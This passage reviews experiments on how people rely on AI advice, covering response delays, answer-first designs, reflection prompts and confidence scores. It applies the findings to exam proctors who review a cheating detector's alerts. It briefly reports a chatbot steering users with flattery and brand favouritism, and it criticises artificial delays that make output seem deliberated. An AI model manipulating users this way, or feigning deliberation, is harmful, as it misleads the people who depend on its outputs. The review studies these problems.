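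On the doubtful cases, people with no AI and people in the "time based on confidence" group all had 25 seconds. When the AI was wrong, the group without it was right 61.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the group that saw its answers. The extra time didn't undo the effect of seeing a wrong answer first. If that holds for real reviewers, when they see the AI's answer may matter more than how long they spend on it.

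When the AI had high confidence, people in the "time based on confidence" group had only 10 seconds and agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the groups with constant or random time. This also surprised Rastogi and colleagues, who had expected the short time to increase agreement. They suspect that the timing made people distrust the AI. These participants got long periods only when the AI had low confidence, so they had more time to notice its weaknesses and may have concluded that it was worse than it was. Showing participants the reason for the timing reduced the problem.

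### What a wait suggests about quality

A wait can also affect reviewers through what they think it means. A long pause might suggest that the AI considered the case carefully, or that something is wrong with the software. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, examined this in seven studies with 1,928 people in total. In most of them, participants read that a prediction had come "immediately" or "after a long pause", without experiencing the pause themselves, then rated how accurate they thought it was.

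In one study, 486 people considered sales forecasts from either a colleague or an algorithm. On a seven-point scale, they rated a colleague's slow forecasts as much more accurate than quick ones (4.85 against 3.34), but an algorithm's slow forecasts as slightly less accurate (4.69 against 4.91). People thought slowness meant more effort in both cases. But most thought forecasting was difficult for a person and easy for an algorithm, and they didn't see extra effort on an easy task as a sign of accuracy.

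In another study, 236 people each rated 12 football predictions from an algorithm that was either always fast or always slow. The penalty for slowness grew with experience, from 0.44 points on the first prediction to 0.78 points on the last. Efendić and colleagues also found an effect with money at stake, when they gave 200 people a list of predictions with response times of about 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. Each person picked three predictions that would earn a small bonus if they came true, and people chose a fast one 63.5% of the time. The preference was stronger among Americans, who knew less about the English football league, than among Britons. People may rely more on speed as a clue when they can't judge the prediction itself.

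Other experiments have found the opposite. In *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*, Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) gave 116 students AI advice in a laboratory and paid them based on their performance. Students showed less algorithm aversion, or reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, when the AI took a long time to respond, both on tasks that called for quick thinking and on those that called for slow thinking.

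In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 regular users of AI assistants to use a language model for three writing or advice tasks, such as inventing a slogan or improving an email to a friend who was considering a career change. The model's first word appeared 2, 9 or 20 seconds after each request, and the rest of the text arrived at the same speed for everyone.

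The same model produced all the answers, but people rated them as less thoughtful on a seven-point scale when they came after 2 seconds (5.76) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11). They also rated the answers as less useful after 2 seconds (6.19) than after 9 (6.44), but the 20-second group didn't differ significantly from either. The groups did not differ significantly in trust or behaviour, including how many requests people made and how often they copied or pasted text.

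Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five described using the time productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next request, and all five had 9-second waits. These results are much less encouraging than the interviews by Park and colleagues. Writing a slogan may leave people less to think about during a wait than estimating something already on the screen.

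The differences in ratings were small and may partly reflect which participants were excluded. Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. Half a second of network delay would exclude someone from the 2-second group but not from the 20-second group, so the groups may have differed slightly in ways other than their waits. The tasks also had no planted errors, so the experiment can't show whether a delay affects how well people catch mistakes.

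### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation for the conflict is how difficult people think the task is. Efendić and colleagues tested this in two studies of 100 people each. Some predictions were supposedly easy, because nine or ten pieces of information were available, and others very difficult, because only one or two were. People rated slow answers as more accurate than fast ones for the difficult predictions, but for the easy predictions they rated them as less accurate in one study and about the same in the other. A sales forecast may seem like routine calculation for a computer, whereas advice about a friend's career seems to need some thought.

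Expectations may also have changed since 2020. Efendić and colleagues speculate that a slow algorithm might have seemed faulty. Today, many people use language models that offer a choice between a quick answer and a slower one with more reasoning, so they have some reason to associate slowness with quality. Even so, some participants who waited 20 seconds in 2026 wondered whether their internet connection had failed.

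The experiments also differed in whether people actually waited for an answer or only read that it came slowly. Waiting gives people extra time to think about the case, which reading about a delay does not, but it can also shape their impression of the algorithm, and the two can have different effects. If people follow a slow algorithm more, they may have checked its advice and found it good, or the pause may just have impressed them. A test that measures only trust or agreement can't distinguish between these explanations.

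H and F can help separate them. If a wait makes every alert seem more carefully considered, both will fall, and if it makes the detector seem faulty, both will rise. Neither impression indicates which alerts are wrong, so neither can improve discrimination when the wait is the same for every case. If proctors use the time to study the recording, H should rise without a matching rise in F.

### Unearned trust

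A pause could mislead a proctor by making the detector seem more thorough than it is. In the earlier Bayesian example, the proctor believed an alert was twice as likely for a copier as for an honest candidate, and rejected it at odds of 2/3. If a 20-second pause leads the proctor to believe that an alert is four times as likely for a copier, the odds rise to 4/3 and the proctor upholds the alert. Yet the detector is no more accurate, and it may have finished running before the recording opened.

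The wording on the screen could make this worse. Buçinca and colleagues showed participants the message "AI is processing the image", although their experiment had no real AI system. The message may have been useful there, but in a live review system it would credit the AI with deliberation that never took place. Tan and colleagues cite the term "performative deliberation" for such designs and worry that novices may be more likely than experts to trust slow answers too much. They recommend telling people about deliberate delays or giving them some control over the pace. They also suggest that developers of writing assistants might slow their products down, since fast answers seem less thoughtful. That may make sense for a company that wants satisfied users, but an organisation that wants reviewers to catch errors has no reason to make the output look better than it is.

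A more honest message for the exam provider would be "Watch the recording first. The alert will appear in 20 seconds." This gives the proctor the real reason for the wait and explains what to do during it. None of these experiments compared such a message with one that gives a false reason, so its benefit is a reasonable guess.

Delays that vary from case to case carry an additional risk. Suppose the exam provider tried to give doubtful cases more time by making proctors wait longer before seeing low-confidence alerts. A proctor who took long waits as a sign of careful analysis would then trust the least reliable alerts most. Showing the confidence level with each alert would make that misunderstanding less likely.

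### Minimum dwell time

Advice to slow people down is common. For example, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends friction, such as an extra click or a disclaimer, at critical decision points. But very little of the evidence is about a minimum dwell time.

No published experiment seems to lock the accept button for some reviewers, leave it unlocked for others, and measure how both groups treat right and wrong outputs. The first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues comes closest, because people saw the AI's answer with the case and couldn't move on early. But everyone had a fixed amount of time and couldn't take longer, so there was no comparison with people working at their own pace. The two 2026 experiments varied other things. Tan and colleagues varied the wait before the output, and the pathology experiment varied time pressure.

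A simple experiment could compare three groups of reviewers, none with a time limit. The first group would see the AI's output immediately and could accept or reject it at any time. The second would also see it immediately but would have to wait 20 seconds before deciding. The third would wait 20 seconds for the output to appear and could then decide at any time. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether it is better to put the wait before or after the output appears, which can't be determined from the experiments so far.

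A minimum review time is hard to test mainly because it affects only decisions that would otherwise be faster. Suppose proctors decide 30% of wrong alerts in under 20 seconds and catch 30% of those. If the minimum raised the share caught among those alerts to 45%, H would rise by only 4.5 points across all wrong alerts, for example from 50% to 54.5%. By the formula used earlier, detecting that rise would take about 1,900 independent judgments of wrong alerts in each group, compared with 167 for a rise of 15 points.

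The provider could get around this by using past records to find the proctors who usually decide quickly, and randomising only them. The result would apply only to quick proctors, whose behaviour a minimum dwell time is meant to change. Analysing only the fast decisions afterwards wouldn't work, because the group with the minimum wouldn't have any.

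## Experiments that make reviewers answer first or complete an extra step

An answer-first design or a prompt requires the reviewer to produce something before moving on, such as a verdict, a list of assumptions or a written reason, which a plain wait does not. The reviewer can still type the first thing that comes to mind. Buçinca and colleagues tested two designs that required an action, "update" and "on demand", but their pooled results don't show whether asking for an answer works by itself.

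### What a first answer shows

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) write in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that officials in public bodies usually see the software's assessment first, then click one button to confirm it or another to modify it. This leaves no record of what the official would have decided alone.

When reviewers record an answer before seeing the AI's, researchers can count corrections, where a reviewer switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and corruptions, where a reviewer switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to count both. In the study, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. One version of the screen showed the AI's prediction beside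 the faces. In another version, people answered first, saw the prediction only if it contradicted them, and then answered again. The table shows the results for the answer-first version, scaled to 1,000 pairs.

| | AI right (925 pairs) | AI wrong (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer agreed with the AI, so no prediction appeared | 827 (right) | 19 (wrong) |
| First answer disagreed, person switched | 58 (corrections) | 9 (corruptions) |
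| First answer disagreed, person didn't switch | 40 (wrong) | 47 (right) |

People changed wrong answers to right ones far more often than the reverse, and accuracy rose from 88.3% on the first answer to 93.2% on the last. But answering first didn't help people catch the AI's errors. When people saw predictions immediately, they accepted 21 of the 75 wrong ones and rejected 56 of the 925 right ones. When they answered first, they ended up accepting 28 wrong ones and rejecting 40 right ones. People distinguished right predictions from wrong ones about equally well in both versions (a d′ of about 2.1 with immediate predictions and 2.0 with answer-first), so the main change was that they sided with the AI slightly more often, whether or not it was right. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions.

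Kokje and colleagues attribute the extra missed errors to the 19 pairs that people and the AI got wrong in the same way, because people saw no contradiction that would prompt them to look again. They report that the answer-first version did better once they left those pairs out. That comparison unfairly favors the answer-first version, because it removes the wrong predictions that people found hardest from that version but keeps them in the other. Shared errors would also matter in a live system, because a screen that shows the alert only when the detector and the proctor disagree gives the proctor no reason to reconsider if an unfamiliar keyboard fools both.

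In another of their experiments, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's prediction, much like the "on demand" design, and did so for about 27% of pairs. They tended to follow the predictions they asked for, probably because they were unsure. Compared with always seeing the prediction, having to ask made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. They were somewhat more accurate when it was wrong, but that difference wasn't significant, and overall accuracy was no better.

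### Answering first under time pressure

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested whether the value of answering first depends on how rushed people are. Participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. Each alien had a best medicine, worth 1 point, and an acceptable but inferior one, worth half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, the inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also gave a short explanation that people could check against the rules.

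In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Overreliance here means giving the AI's answer when that answer was wrong or inferior.

| | Average score | Time per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No time pressure** | | | |
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 s | – |
| AI advice shown immediately | 0.77 | 76 s | 41% |
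| Answer first, then AI advice | 0.79 | 79 s | 36% |
| **Time pressure** | | | |
| No AI | 0.51 | 44 s | – |
| AI advice shown immediately | 0.74 | 41 s | 59% |
| Answer first, then AI advice | 0.76 | 55 s | 44% |

Without time pressure, answering first did not significantly change any measure in the table. Under time pressure, people who immediately saw the advice relied on it much more, and answering first reduced overreliance by 15 percentage points. This suggests that answering first helps mainly when people would otherwise rush.

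Even then, the average score rose by only 0.02, which was not statistically significant. The AI gave a wrong or inferior answer to about 40 of every 100 puzzles, so a 15-point fall in overreliance means that people avoided about six more of its mistakes per 100 puzzles. If they had found the best medicine in those six cases, the average score should have risen by roughly 0.045. Chance may explain the shortfall, but people may also have replaced some of the AI's mistakes with their own or rejected more of its good advice.

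Answering first also took 14 seconds longer per puzzle under pressure. At these speeds, someone who saw the advice immediately would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and score about 22 points, while someone who answered first would finish 22 puzzles and score about 17. An exam provider might still prefer the slower method, because a late certificate does less harm than a false accusation, but it would need more proctors to clear the same queue.

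Some people got a random mix of puzzles with no advice, immediate advice and advice after a first answer. Without time pressure, they overrelied on immediate advice significantly more than people who always received it immediately. A test that randomised puzzles instead of people would therefore have exaggerated the benefit of answering first. Time pressure also had a lasting effect in an earlier experiment, in which 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks. After their first timed block, people kept working fast in the untimed ones.

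Swaroop and colleagues found that people who overrelied on AI advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering first raised this group's accuracy from 55% to 70%. It slowed the others down and gave them no clear benefit. An organisation could in principle use calibration cases to identify reviewers who accept too much AI advice, and require only them to answer first. But this analysis was exploratory and covered only the people given mixed advice, who probably numbered about 45 before they were split into two groups.

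Results from the puzzles may also understate the effect of answering first. Participants had everything they needed on the screen, and Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar logic puzzles may have kept people thinking analytically even without answering first. A proctor reviewing the thousandth alert of the month works more by routine, which answering first could interrupt.

### Radiologists who read the scan first

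AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart: without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale like the one radiologists use to grade suspicion of cancer, making those recommendations wrong but still plausible.

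Radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before deciding in some cases and only after an initial reading in others. Without heatmaps, they followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it first. When they read the mammogram first, they changed a correct reading to match the altered recommendation in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). Reading the mammogram first evidently didn't stop radiologists from deferring to the AI afterwards.

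The two figures count slightly different things, because the 33.9% covers only correct readings that radiologists abandoned. It leaves out cases where the first reading already matched the AI's wrong answer, so the full rate of overreliance after a first reading could have been higher. The experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit, since even if the cases were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 percentage points either way. Half of the mammograms showed cancer and the AI was wrong far more often than a clinical system would be, so the rates themselves won't apply to ordinary screening.

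With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. Practice may explain part of this fall, which was much larger than any from the first reading, because the heatmaps always came in the last session, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice. After adjustment, the odds ratio for following a recommendation shown first was 0.56, which corresponds to a smaller fall, from 36% to about 24%. If the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original finding, they may also have contradicted the altered recommendations in a way they wouldn't contradict a genuine error.

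The researchers suggest that safer practice may require an unaided first reading and a written record of it. The record would at least let a hospital compare how often readers changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's output with how often they corrected a mistake. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) summarises an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues that better supports using a first reading to prevent overreliance. Among 19 radiologists reading X-rays, those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output agreed with the AI less and found it less helpful. Lower agreement is an improvement only if the added disagreements are mostly with the AI's wrong answers.

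### Prompts about an AI's plan

An extra step can also come after the AI output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 participants writing tasks in which an AI set out a plan of the steps it proposed to follow and produced a draft. Three groups had to answer short questions about the plan before they could judge whether the draft was ready to use. Participants in the first group were asked to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, those in the second to say what would happen to the result if a key step changed, and those in the third to do both. A control group answered no questions.

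For a proctor, a question about assumptions might be "What does this alert take for granted about the candidate?" One answer is that the candidate is using a familiar keyboard. A what-if question might be "Would the alert still make sense if the candidate had typed from notes?" The first question leads the proctor to look for a weakness in the alert as it stands, while the second leads them to consider a case that didn't happen.

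The assumptions questions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Adding the what-if questions brought no further benefit and may have done harm, yet participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. As with the forcing designs in the meal experiment, people's preferences poorly predicted what reduced their errors.

A question that invites people to find fault could also lead them to reject good drafts. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the forcing designs in the meal experiment reduced reliance on correct suggestions as well as incorrect ones. An organisation that wants to copy the assumptions prompt should therefore test whether it increases underreliance among its own reviewers, using calibration cases that include sound plans and drafts.

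### Extra steps in chatbot conversations

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared a warning alone with a warning that required a written response. The software it tested monitors a chatbot conversation and warns the user about manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a particular brand. In an experiment with 150 people, those without the software followed 71.7% of the recommendations that the chatbot was steering them towards. People who got a warning when the manipulation occurred followed 53.7%. Those who also had to write a response followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from the rate in either of the other groups.

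With about 30 people per group, the experiment is too small to show that the writing did harm, but it gives no reason to think the writing helped. The percentages cover only the recommendations that the chatbot was pushing, so people who became suspicious of everything it suggested would have scored as well as people who had learned to spot manipulation. The experiment also counted how often people flagged manipulative messages, and at least half of each group flagged none.

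Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tried six kinds of friction with 24 people who were using a chatbot for short writing tasks:

- write a prompt of at least 20 words, for a reply about half as long as the prompt
- draft an answer before the chatbot replied
- hold down four keys at the corners of the keyboard to see the reply
- move a slider to reveal the reply for 15 seconds at a time
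- receive only one sentence per turn
- receive only questions, never answers

Chen and Gero also considered a long delay before each reply, but dropped it because it might feel like a punishment in a quick exchange.

All six made the tasks slower and more demanding and made people feel that the writing was more their own, but only some improved memory of the content. The experiment measured involvement, not whether people caught the chatbot's mistakes, and feeling responsible for a text doesn't protect against errors in it. The results do help explain why some extra steps might work better than others. Friction supported involvement when the effort went into the task itself, and got in the way when the effort went into managing the interface. Drafting an answer gives a reviewer something to compare with the AI's answer, while holding down four keys occupies both hands without helping the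 reviewer judge that answer.

### Three forcing designs that did not reduce bias

The most important contrary result comes from a study of decisions about people in psychiatric crisis, which Vejandla, Ray and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. According to the summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 373 people assessed the risk of violence using biased AI recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the effect of that bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

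This result deserves at least as much weight as the successes, because the experiment was nearly twice the size of the one with meals and concerned the kind of decision that organisations most want a human to check. Failing to find an effect in 373 people doesn't rule out a small one, but it counts against treating forcing designs as a general remedy for overreliance.

Need for cognition may be part of the explanation. A forcing design can make people stop or type something, but it can't make them think hard, and people who dislike effortful thinking may do only what the screen requires. Buçinca and colleagues had also found clearer benefits among people who enjoy such thinking.

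The type of error may matter more. In an earlier experiment on the same kind of decision, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were supposed to call the police only if they thought the man described might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or Black and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

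Suppose an AI recommends sending the police for 60% of calls about Black men and for 40% of otherwise identical calls about white men. The bias is obvious to someone who compares hundreds of calls, but a reviewer sees one call at a time, and if the call is ambiguous, sending the police may seem reasonable even after careful thought. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people could notice that a suggested ingredient was already low in carbohydrates. If the 373 participants judged summaries like those from the hotline, the forcing designs may have made them think about cases that contained no sign of the AI's error.

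In the earlier experiment, recommendations that told people what to do biased their decisions, but flags that only described a risk did not. Changing the form of the output might therefore work better here than adding a step before or after it. An organisation worried about this kind of bias should also calculate H and F separately for each affected group, because an average over all cases could hide the bias.

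### Ophthalmologists' objections about time

Bach and colleagues asked ophthalmologists what they thought of extra steps. At Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, an AI system marks signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, on images of the retina. The ophthalmologist has an hour from receiving the images to assess them, while the patient waits at the hospital. The system detects only this disease, so an image without marks may still show glaucoma or a tumour. An ophthalmologist who starts from the AI's marks could miss these, which is a good reason to look at the image before seeing the marks.

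Bach and colleagues built a prototype with three steps meant to reduce anchoring: looking at the case before seeing the AI's assessment, justifying the decision, and considering the opposite conclusion. The six ophthalmologists who evaluated it accepted that anchoring was a danger, and they generally thought the steps could help them stay focused through the day. But they worried about the extra time, especially for steps that required them to enter something. They disagreed about whether the steps would improve diagnosis, and some believed their accuracy couldn't improve.

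That last belief is a weak objection, since even the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment followed altered recommendations in about three cases in ten. The objection about time is stronger, but the added time seems to vary a lot. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in how long radiologists took when they answered first, perhaps because they had to examine the X-ray in either case. In the alien puzzles, answering first added 3 seconds without time pressure and 14 seconds with it. Writing a justification would presumably take longer than recording a diagnosis that the doctor has to make anyway.

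The ophthalmologists thought the extra steps were more valuable for complex cases. Requiring them only for those cases would save time, but the hospital would need a way to identify complex cases before a doctor had looked at them. If it used the AI's confidence for this, doctors would skip the extra steps on errors the AI made with high confidence.

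## Experiments that show a confidence score beside a prediction

A confidence score takes almost no time to read, unlike the extra steps that worried the ophthalmologists. People respond to the score in most experiments. But it can improve their decisions only if they do better than the AI on cases where its confidence is low, and that seems to happen much less often.

### Following the score without deciding better

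Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants saw, next to each fact, how many people out of ten with that characteristic earned more than $50,000, which gave them some of the information the AI had. They practised on 20 cases, then judged 40 more. Each time, they made their own prediction first, then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The submit button stayed locked for ten seconds on every case, so participants were less hurried than many reviewers.

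Without the score, people switched to the AI's prediction about equally often whether or not the AI was confident. With the score, they switched more often when the AI's confidence was above 80% and slightly less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same for people who had to decide whether to use the AI's prediction without seeing it. But the score did not significantly change the accuracy of the final predictions.

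The reason seems to be that the same cases were hard for people and the AI. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands, from 50–60% up to 90–100%, and the AI was right 75% of the time overall. People working alone were right 65% of the time and did worse than the AI in every band. They would therefore have gained nothing by routinely trusting their own judgment, even in the lowest band, where a calibrated AI is right only about 55% of the time. They followed the AI more in the highest bands, but they already agreed with it on most of those cases.

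Some participants knew the person's marital status, which the AI lacked, but this didn't help either. This was a weak test of complementary knowledge, because leaving out marital status lowered the AI's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. The experiment was also small, with 36 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a gain in accuracy of less than about 4 percentage points.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report results separately for right and wrong AI answers. They gave students either visual pattern puzzles or logic questions from the American law school admission test, with 20 students for each version of the screen. The AI was right on six of every ten questions. Some students saw only its answer, and others also saw the probability it gave to each option.

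| | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions, with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Visual puzzles, with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Visual puzzles, with probabilities and an automatic rule | 95.0% | 31.2% | 69.5% |

On the logic questions, students who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's errors but rejected more of its right answers, and their accuracy was slightly lower. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The pattern would fit a display that only made students warier. The probabilities weren't much help in telling right answers from wrong ones, since the AI often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

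The AI's probabilities for the visual puzzles were more spread out. The students who saw them had the highest accuracy of any group on those puzzles, though not significantly higher than the other groups with AI help. Cohen and colleagues calculated that these students' accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if the software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was much higher than the second-highest, and kept the student's answer otherwise.

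So the probabilities contained useful information that students weren't using. Most of the gain came from correct AI answers that students had overridden, and the rule would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors than the students did. The calculation probably overstates the rule's benefit, because it reused the students' answers after the experiment. Still, it suggests that some reviewers need help acting on high scores as well as low ones.

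### Confidence and track record

Reviewers often know something about both a system's overall accuracy and its confidence in each case. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested which matters more. With a model's help, online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. The researchers randomly varied how confident the model was, how accurate they said it was, and how accurate it was in practice.

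The model's confidence affected how likely people thought its predictions were to be right, but had no reliable effect on how often they followed those predictions or how much they said they trusted the model. Both the stated and the observed accuracy affected all three. After people had seen the model perform, its observed accuracy had a larger effect than its confidence on everything except how likely they thought its predictions were to be right.

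However, some of these contrasts are small. In one analysis by Rechkemmer and Yin, stated accuracy explained 0.8% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction, and confidence explained 0.5%. Both effects are small, though only the first was statistically significant. Confidence did explain 11% of the variation in belief, so people noticed it.

This result is compatible with the income experiment because the two studies made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues showed each person both high and low scores, and measured whether people treated those cases differently. Rechkemmer and Yin compared people who saw a generally confident model with people who saw a generally unconfident one. A proctor might well give more weight to an alert marked 95% than to one marked 60% on the same screen, but not follow a detector more just because all its scores are high.

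Rechkemmer and Yin also warn that people may rely too much on accuracy observed over a few cases. A model that is right 80% of the time can easily get anywhere from 13 to 19 of 20 predictions right. An A/B test of a confidence display should therefore give both groups the same information about the system's overall accuracy and run long enough for early luck to average out.

### Scores that are too high or too low

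Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when the confidence scores are wrong. In their first experiment, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. After answering, they saw the AI's answer, with its confidence shown as a percentage and a pointer on a coloured bar, and could change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

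In a second experiment, another 126 people received extra help. They read whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, then judged ten practice photographs with feedback on each answer. After that, they judged 30 photographs without feedback, as in the first experiment.

| AI's average confidence | Noticed the scores were wrong, without help | Noticed, with help | Accuracy gained from the AI, without help | Accuracy gained, with help |
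|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (about right) | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Without help, most people thought the wrong confidence scores were about right. People with the overconfident AI relied more on its wrong advice, and people with the underconfident AI ignored more of its correct advice. In both cases, an error of ten points in the average score removed about 40% of the benefit of having the AI.

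After getting this help, about three-quarters of people recognised the problem. With the overconfident AI, their misuse of wrong advice fell from 41% to 32% on the researchers' measure. But they also ignored more of its right advice, so their accuracy hardly changed. They trusted both its scores and its answers less, even though the answers were as good as those the other groups received.

The warning's wording may have contributed to this. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the actual one. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback. The estimated effect of the help comes from comparing two separate experiments, not from random assignment.

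Correcting the scores seems much better than warning reviewers about them. An organisation that knows its detector's scores are ten points too high can lower them, so that proctors don't have to do the arithmetic on every alert. Matching the average score to the average accuracy isn't enough, though. Li and colleagues did only that, so their "well-calibrated" AI could still have been overconfident on some photographs and underconfident on others.

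*Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* reports an experiment in which 130 people monitored software that sorted images. One version gave high confidence scores whether it was right or wrong, and the other gave scores that better matched its accuracy. People did better with the second version.

### Effects on people's own confidence

A confidence display can also change how confident reviewers are in their own judgments. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people make three sets of 40 income predictions, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80%. People's confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's in the second set and only part of the way back in the third.

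Their accuracy without the AI stayed at about 64%, so someone who fully adopted the AI's level of confidence would be overconfident by 16 points. Feedback after each answer weakened the effect, probably because it reminded people how often they were wrong. No group worked alone throughout, so some of the change may have come from practice. Everyone also worked with the same AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether an AI that reported low confidence would lower people's confidence.

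Such a shift could affect how often reviewers override the AI. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, when 27 students disagreed with the AI, those who were least sure of their first answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, and those who were most sure switched 36% of the time. A proctor who gains confidence without gaining skill might therefore reject more alerts, both correct and incorrect. Because the effect lasts, it could also carry over from one screen to another, which is another reason to randomise proctors instead of cases.

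In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that forecasts how much care a ward will need and how many staff will be absent. Sixteen ward managers and nurses tried it with and without a shaded band around the forecast. A wider band meant a less certain forecast. Participants' confidence in their decisions averaged 5.00 out of 7 without the band and 3.94 with it.

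The band made participants less confident, but often did not help them see which forecasts to doubt. Lower confidence would be an improvement if it reflected a better understanding of the forecasts, but many participants misread the band despite an information button that explained it. The researchers asked which days had the most and least certain forecasts, and scored the answers from 0 to 1, counting both missed days and wrongly named ones as errors. The average scores were only 0.38 for the most certain days and 0.31 for the least certain. Participants averaged 0.94 when asked which days needed a staffing change.

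A third version added a comparison of past forecasts with what had happened. Confidence was 4.44, which wasn't significantly different from confidence in either of the other two versions. Participants always saw this version last, so practice may have helped. The questions tested people's ability to read the charts rather than to spot a bad forecast, so the effect on overreliance is unknown.

### Scores adjusted to the reviewer

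The theory of human-aligned calibration predicts that a confidence score will be more useful if it fits the reviewer's confidence. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* describes a test of this with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from it. The player then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change the guess. Players were split into groups, and for the first three groups the AI's confidence was perfectly calibrated.

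The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards to show. In the worst-aligned group, the game tended to show black cards when the pile had more red cards than the AI's score implied, and red cards when it had fewer. A player who saw mostly black cards and became more doubtful about red was therefore often adjusting their view in the wrong direction. The other two groups saw either a fair sample or cards biased in the helpful direction.

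Among players whose first guess wasn't the best one available, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But these players had also seen different cards, so the result doesn't show what an organisation could achieve by changing the score alone.

The fourth group, which provides that test, saw the same misleading kind of cards as the worst-aligned group. But the researchers had adjusted the AI's scores by multicalibration, using data from 302 other players. The adjustment cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. Players made the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

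A gain of 2 points could be worthwhile in a system that handles thousands of cases. The researchers expect a larger gain from finer adjustments or more data. But if seeing the AI's confidence changes the reviewer's confidence, as in the income experiment, adjustments based on reviewers' earlier confidence would gradually go out of date.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues used data from the card game and another study to check whether aligned scores are easier to learn from. The real alignment was imperfect, but a simulated learner that assumed it was perfect could still make better decisions than one that made no such assumption, as long as a weaker form of alignment held. The learners were algorithms, so this is only indirect evidence about human reviewers.

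### Percentages, colours, words and flags

None of these experiments compares a percentage with a colour or a verbal label while keeping everything else the same. Rollwagen and colleagues cite work on skin cancer screening by Cao and colleagues, who found that people relied on the AI more appropriately when its uncertainty was shown as a frequency. A frequency such as "right 8 times out of 10" may be easier to understand than a probability. But Zhang and colleagues also used a frequency, and accuracy did not improve.

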